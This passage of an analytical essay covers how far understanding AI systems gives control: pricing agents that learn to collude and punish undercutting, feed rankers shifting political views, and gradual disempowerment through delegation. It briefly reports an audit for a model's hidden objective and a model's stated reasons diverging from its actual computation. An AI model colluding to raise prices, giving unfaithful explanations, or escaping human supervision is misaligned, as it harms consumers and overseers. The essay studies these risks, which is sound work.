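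Understanding a model's function matters more as failures become rarer or harder to undo. It would also let the model's owner change one behaviour and know in advance what else would change. An owner who understands only how the model was trained can try to make the same change by retraining, but has to look for side effects afterwards and can miss any they don't think to measure.

Some control requires neither kind of understanding. A company can prevent a chatbot from sending money by giving it no access to an account. As long as the restriction holds, it protects even against behaviour that engineers didn't foresee. But restrictions like this can't help when the answers themselves are dangerous, unless the company is willing to stop the chatbot from answering.

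Partly understanding a model's function can make up for some of the weakness of testing. Suppose engineers find a feature inside the chatbot that is active in one response in a million, and have good reason to think a certain dangerous answer can occur only when it is active. They test 10,000 varied prompts that activate the feature and see no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is again 3 in 10,000, but it now applies only to responses in which the feature is active. At a billion responses a day, about 1,000 responses activate the feature, so the bound is 0.3 failures a day instead of 300,000. The auditors who looked for a model's hidden objective similarly used internal features to decide where to search. The engineers' bound is only as reliable as their belief that the dangerous answer can't occur when the feature is inactive.

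## What control over society-wide effects requires

A structural outcome is an effect on a market or a society that no single output causes. Suppose every petrol station in a town lets software set its prices, and petrol becomes more expensive. Each price may be a sensible response to the others, and correcting one of them for an afternoon would change very little. By contrast, a company can prevent the harm from a nerve agent recipe by stopping its chatbot from giving that answer.

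Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where a person does harm on purpose, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their historical example involves neither misuse nor a malfunction. On one account of the First World War, European railway schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it.

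They suggest asking how much the risk would fall if one person or one system behaved differently. If it would hardly fall, it makes more sense to study the situation, as someone investigating an avalanche might ask what made the slope so steep. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category defined by the importance of structural causes has vague boundaries. The category of structural outcomes has vague boundaries too. For example, one station owner can greatly affect petrol prices in a town with two stations, but can do almost nothing about them in a city with hundreds.

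A model's society-wide effects depend on how people and other systems respond to it. Even an owner who understood both its training and its function could therefore lack knowledge of effects, which is the ability to say what a deployed model does to the people, markets or institutions around it.

### Two small tables and a high price

Simulated shopkeepers provide an unusually clean example, because nothing about them is hidden. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of learning programs, or agents, set prices for two competing firms. Each firm pays 1 to make a unit of its product. If it charges p₁ and its rival charges p₂, it sells the quantity

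q₁ = e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy neither product. The firm's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price maximizes the firms' combined profit.

| Price that both firms charge | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 |
| 1.78 | 0.323 |
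| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 |

In each period, the two agents simultaneously each choose one of 15 prices. Each agent remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price, which makes 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total profit it will earn if it charges price a in situation s and chooses the best prices afterwards, with profits counting for 5% less for each period of delay.

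The agents start by choosing prices at random and gradually do so less often. In the experiment that Calvano's group examined most closely, an agent still picks a random price 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% of the time after a million. Otherwise it charges the price with the highest number in the current row. After each period it corrects one cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

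Here π is the profit it has just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest number in the new row. The learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last time and do so again. Suppose also that the cell for this choice holds 6.00, the highest number in its row. The new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.323 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 6.003. If nothing changed, the cell's value would gradually rise to 0.323/0.05 = 6.46, the discounted value of earning 0.323 forever.

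These few lines describe the whole training process. Calvano and colleagues ran it 1,000 times with different random choices, stopping each run once neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%), and the average was 85%. Other settings for learning and exploration gave averages between 70% and 90%. The average was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The agents never communicated, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

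The researchers then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. In many sessions both agents had settled on 1.78. An agent that cut to 1.62 earned 0.355 that period instead of 0.323. In the next period the other agent typically dropped to about 1.54, and the first agent charged only slightly more. At 1.54 each agent earns about 0.250, so the first agent lost more than twice what it had gained. Prices climbed back after five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and Calvano's group concluded that the agents had learned to punish each other for undercutting.

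Agents that couldn't benefit from punishment mostly competed. Agents with no memory made little extra profit. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the agents gave much less weight to future profits, the extra profit fell to 16%, and as much as 12% could come from limiting the agents to 15 prices.

A trained agent's behaviour is a list of 225 prices, one for each situation, so anyone can look up what the agent would do in every case it could face. But the market price depends on both firms' lists. If firm A's list has 1.78 as the response to (1.78, 1.78), the price will stay at 1.78 only if firm B's list has the same entry. How prices return to that level after a disturbance also depends on both lists at every step. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with partners from other sessions, the extra profit at first fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the new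 partners went on learning.

### What the readable tables left in dispute

Calvano's group had a complete list of each agent's responses, but found the lists hard to describe. They varied so much between sessions that averaging them produced no recognizable pattern, even among sessions that had settled on the same prices. The group therefore ran experiments on the agents.

Six years later, economists still disagree about what those experiments showed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, stopped the learning and tested the finished lists. They found the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut. But when they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, its partner still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. It would be strange for a cartel to punish a member for raising its price,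 although, as they point out, a rule that punishes every departure from the agreed price is logically possible.

They also traced where each pair would go from all 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same price or the same cycle of prices, so prices would recover from a disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano's group had noticed this in 92% of its sessions and took it as evidence that the agents had learned how to resume cooperation. The group also argued that prices weren't merely settling back, because after a small forced cut both agents cut further before recovering, which makes sense as punishment but would be odd otherwise. Still, a list of 225 prices can produce almost any path of prices, so the extra dip isn't decisive.

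The sharpest disagreement is over whether a clever rival could beat a trained agent. Calvano and colleagues found "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best possible plan against each agent's fixed list earned 17.5% more than the partner was earning. They suggest that the earlier calculation considered a single departure from the usual price, while theirs allows a whole sequence. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, they also stopped training after two million periods, whether or not the agents had settled. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4%. On their account, prices stay high because neither agent ever tries the more profitable plan.

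Their calculation is exact and so hard to dismiss, but it assumes a perfect rival that has the other firm's list. A real competitor would have to discover the profitable plan by losing money on bad ones. The dispute matters to a competition authority because the two explanations suggest different remedies. The authority could look for threatening rules and ban them if threats keep prices high, but it would do better to disrupt the pairing if prices are high because two agents have adapted to each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that swapping partners, with learning switched off, lowered prices from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If the agents kept learning, prices might rise again, as they did with Calvano's agents.

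Knowledge of the training process has been more directly useful. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that short-sighted agents learn to price competitively if, after each period, they also update their estimates for the prices they didn't charge. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that agents that explore at random still learn real collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which high prices last once experimentation ends, and a lower limit on the probability that they emerge. Without examining any agent's table of learned values, someone who knew these results could choose a learning rule that made high prices less likely. But it isn't obvious why a firm that profits from high prices would choose one.

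### From simulated sellers to petrol stations

All of this might have little to do with real shops. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Q-learning is also very slow, because it corrects only one cell per period. With typical settings, Calvano's agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Their profits began to rise much earlier, though. The simulated market was also unusually stable. When the researchers let another competitor enter and leave at random, the extra profit fell below 60%, and many price cuts became worthwhile.

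Faster methods weaken the objection about speed. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more modern agent that can choose any price. He found that it could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same pace. In 36% of his simulations, the agents' responses made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut would typically have gained only hundredths of a percent.

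Language models don't need a long training period in the market. In a study first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in a similar simulation. These agents also arrived at high prices, and seemingly harmless changes to their written instructions affected how high the prices were. There is no list of 225 prices to consult for these agents. The models write out reasons for their choices, such as avoiding a price war, but those reasons can differ from the actual calculation, as they did when Claude explained how it adds.

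The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set prices, such as adjusting them more often. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted it, but only if they had competitors nearby. In places with just two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted.

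The pattern suggests that the software reduced competition rather than simply helping stations judge demand, because a station without rivals has no competition to reduce. It doesn't show how the software did this. The programs may have learned something like the behaviour in the simulations, or they may just have matched every price cut so quickly that cutting became pointless. *Learning to Charge More* cites theoretical work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which simple pricing rules lead to higher prices without any coordination. Drivers pay more under either explanation. Assad and her colleagues detected the effect without seeing any of the software, but someone who studied only one station's program could not have detected it.

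### Feeds and political opinion

A feed ranker's effects depend on people, who are less predictable than a table of prices. Twitter was well placed to measure these effects because, when it introduced algorithmic ranking, it kept a random group of users on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group of nearly two million active accounts to find out whose posts the ranker spread further. For example, if a politician's posts reached 10 in every 1,000 accounts on the old feed and 15 in every 1,000 on the ranked one, the ranker had amplified them by 50%. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranker amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

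Several of the researchers worked at Twitter and could examine the ranker, its training data and the code. But when Twitter released the results, it said it didn't know why the ranker favoured the right. It said that finding the cause would be much harder than measuring the effect, because the pattern came from the interaction between people and the platform. Perhaps right-wing politicians wrote posts that drew more replies, or their supporters were quicker to share them.

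Other studies provide partial evidence. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that, compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's ranker amplified posts that expressed anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, the ranker showed far-left users about 22% more of what their far-left friends posted. An average for a whole country can therefore hide quite different effects on different readers.

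*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured what people thought, whereas Huszár's group measured what people saw. In the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, the researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. They could run the experiment without X's involvement only because the site let users choose their feed. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

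Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index combining all the policy and news questions, the difference was a modest 0.12 standard deviations. The ranked feed didn't measurably change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

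Switching the ranker off had no comparable effect. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, calls this asymmetry "the most striking finding" in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch because the chronological feed shows posts from everyone a person follows. Only about a quarter of participants had been on the chronological feed, so the two groups contained different sorts of people, which may also account for some of the asymmetry. A small sample of people leaving the ranked feed can't explain the finding, because that comparison was the larger of the two.

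A feed's owner can learn different things about control from these two studies. With a permanent comparison group like Twitter's, an owner can work as a breeder does, adjusting the ranker, checking whether the political gap narrows and adjusting again, without learning where the gap came from. Gauthier's results show that some changes can't be undone this way. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days, but when an old feed is restored, its readers still follow the accounts they have added and keep any opinions they have formed.

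### An effect that an A/B test misses

Both studies compared users who were on the same network at the same time, so neither could capture all of a ranker's effects. Suppose that 20% of all posts are angry and that a new ranker gives an angry post twice the exposure of a calm one. Angry posts then make up 40 parts in 120, or 33%, of the ranked feed. Writers notice which posts do well and adapt, until 40% of all posts are angry. Angry posts now make up 80 parts in 140, or 57%, of the ranked feed, even though the ranker's weights haven't changed.

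An experiment at this stage would compare the ranked feed, at 57%, with the chronological feed, at 40%, and find an effect of 17 percentage points. But everyone saw 20% before the ranker, so its full effect on people with the ranked feed is 37 points, and it has also doubled the anger that the comparison group sees. To measure both effects, a company would have to give different rankers to whole countries, or to groups of people who rarely read one another's posts.

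Writers do adapt in this way. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranker to favour posts that provoked comments and other interaction. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that, according to the company's internal documents, European political parties had complained that the change pushed them towards more negative posts. Someone who understood the ranker perfectly could have predicted which of two existing posts it would place higher, but would also have needed to know something about politics to predict what the parties would write next.

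Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for effects like these. Under Article 34, they must assess at least once a year the serious risks that their services create for society, including risks to public debate and elections, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, such as changing the recommender system.

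Both articles essentially require a company to know what effects its ranker has, but not to explain why it put one post above another. This is sensible, since a company can learn those effects by experiment. But a yearly assessment is infrequent when engineers retrain the ranker every day. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* cites Kevin Munger's observation that the logic of these systems changes from day to day, so what researchers measured in one election may not apply to the next. A company that relied on ordinary A/B tests could also report the 17 points in good faith and miss the other 20.

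### Two inferences about power

People draw two opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody fully understands these systems. Some argue that humans can't control what they don't understand, so if a function nobody can explain orders the news and sets prices, humans have already lost control of both. Others point out that a feed's owner can choose its objective, retrain it, run experiments on its users and switch it off, while users and regulators mostly can't. They conclude that humans still hold power over these systems, but that it has moved from the public to the owners.

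People can steer a great deal by trial and measurement, so the argument for lost control starts from a false premise. The pricing agents also show that knowing a function perfectly doesn't give people control. Calvano's group lowered the simulated prices by changing δ, a training setting, and reading the tables played no part.

The argument about owners starts from the fact that Musk's company decided which parts of X's ranking system to publish and could remove the chronological feed that made Gauthier's experiment possible.

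| Action | Owner of a feed | A single user | Researchers and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the objective or retrain the ranker | Yes | No | Regulators can demand changes |
| Compare random groups of users | Yes, millions at a time | No | With paid volunteers, if users have a choice of feed |
| Switch the ranker off | For everyone | For herself, if the site allows it | Only through legal action |
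| Reverse what it has already done | No | Partly, by unfollowing accounts | No |

Having these options isn't the same as being free to use them.

### Competition and the off switch

The simulated market can be used to calculate how much profit an owner would lose by turning off her pricing agent. Two firms are each earning 0.323 by charging 1.78, and one owner decides that this is unfair to customers. She turns off her agent and charges the competitive price of 1.473 from then on. If her rival sensibly follows, each firm earns 0.223, so she has controlled the outcome but lost 31% of her profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's trained agents did more or less follow when an opponent always charged the competitive price, lowering their own prices to 12% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

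She can't raise prices alone in the same way. If she charges the monopoly price while her rival stays at 1.473, she earns only 0.118. The trained agents didn't match such an opponent's price either, and went only 22% of the way from 1.473 to the monopoly price. An owner's switch therefore lets her leave a high-price market, but doesn't let her set its price at will.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think that costs of this kind will eventually decide who has influence. They expect that as AI systems become better and faster at choosing investments and suppliers, companies that insist on close human oversight will fall behind those that hand over decisions. Managers who resist this pressure will be replaced by managers who don't. Every owner may still be able to switch the AI systems off, but find that doing so would put them out of business.

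Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a small-scale version from 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough to stop and that engineers had disabled its emergency brake. The engineers understood the brake and had full control over it, but they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. Their new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit at the time.

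Kulveit and colleagues' larger argument is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both need people. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumer spending about 70%. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken, even if interpretability researchers had fully explained every model. People who infer lost control from opaque models may therefore be right to worry but mistaken in treating opacity as the reason.

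The argument also gives reason to doubt that owners will keep the power they have gained. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in a few people, but they think much of that power could instead pass to AI systems, whose work would be too fast and complex for anyone to supervise closely. Anthropic's growing reliance on Claude to write code and run research is an early example of such delegation, though people there still set the direction.

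Competitive pressure varies by market, however. A social network whose users stay because their friends are there can keep them with a slightly less engaging feed. In German towns with two petrol stations, one station that declined the software was enough to prevent margins from rising. Its owner gave up a possible gain but apparently stayed in business.

### People who push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios like Kulveit's treat technology as the driver of history and the public as onlookers. The scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse, such as companies using their profits to win friendlier laws, but almost none that slow the process down. Yet people form opinions about a technology and then organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers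 went on strike in 2023 partly to obtain rules on AI. Jedlička also expects institutions to matter, and he doubts that one process will unfold everywhere because the EU, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

This is a persuasive objection to inevitability but a weaker reason to expect a good result. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he doesn't estimate how much resistance it would take to change the course of events, or who would win. He imagines that people whose jobs depend on AI companies could form a bloc to defend those companies against people whom AI has displaced. Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because states with AI would have more influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for people to organize.

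His critique also complicates the claim about owners, because if public anger can produce strikes and laws, owners have less freedom than their list of options suggests. The Digital Services Act came about partly because people were worried about feeds. But he also gives an example of owners using their freedom, noting that Musk advertised xAI's chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". The company made that choice itself, though a regulator could limit such choices.

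### Power over people and control of an outcome

The two inferences seem to contradict each other because both use "control" loosely. Power over people is the ability to change their circumstances whether or not they consent. Control over an outcome is the ability to bring about an intended result, which also requires knowing what one's actions will lead to. A city council that closes a bridge has power over every driver who uses it, but it still may not know where the traffic jam will form.

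The owner of a large feed can alter what hundreds of millions of people read tomorrow by changing a multiplier in the ranker, but she has much less control over their politics. Huszár's group found the tilt to the right under Twitter's previous management, which gave no sign of having intended it and couldn't explain it. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar tilt under Musk. Whether or not an owner wanted that result, she would have had trouble predicting its size and could not have undone it by switching the ranker off.

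So humans in general can lose control of an outcome while owners gain power over everyone else, and the feed studies contain some evidence of both. An owner's ignorance doesn't protect her users and may make things worse for them, because she can change their circumstances on a large scale without knowing how she is affecting them. Better experiments would reduce that danger, but they would also help her influence an election if she wanted to. Knowledge of effects is safer when outsiders have it too, which is an argument for letting independent researchers run comparisons like Gauthier's without relying on a feature the owner can withdraw.

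Even complete knowledge of effects wouldn't be enough where whoever acts first loses out to competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that such risks call for people to change their behaviour together, through norms and institutions, which they admit are hard to create. In the simulated market, the owner who turned off her agent lost 31% of her profit, and she depended on her rival to do the same. A rule that made every seller use a learning method known to keep prices low would cost them all some profit, but none would lose customers to a rival for obeying it. The officials who wrote the rule would need experimental evidence that it worked and the authority to enforce it, but they wouldn't need to read the tables.
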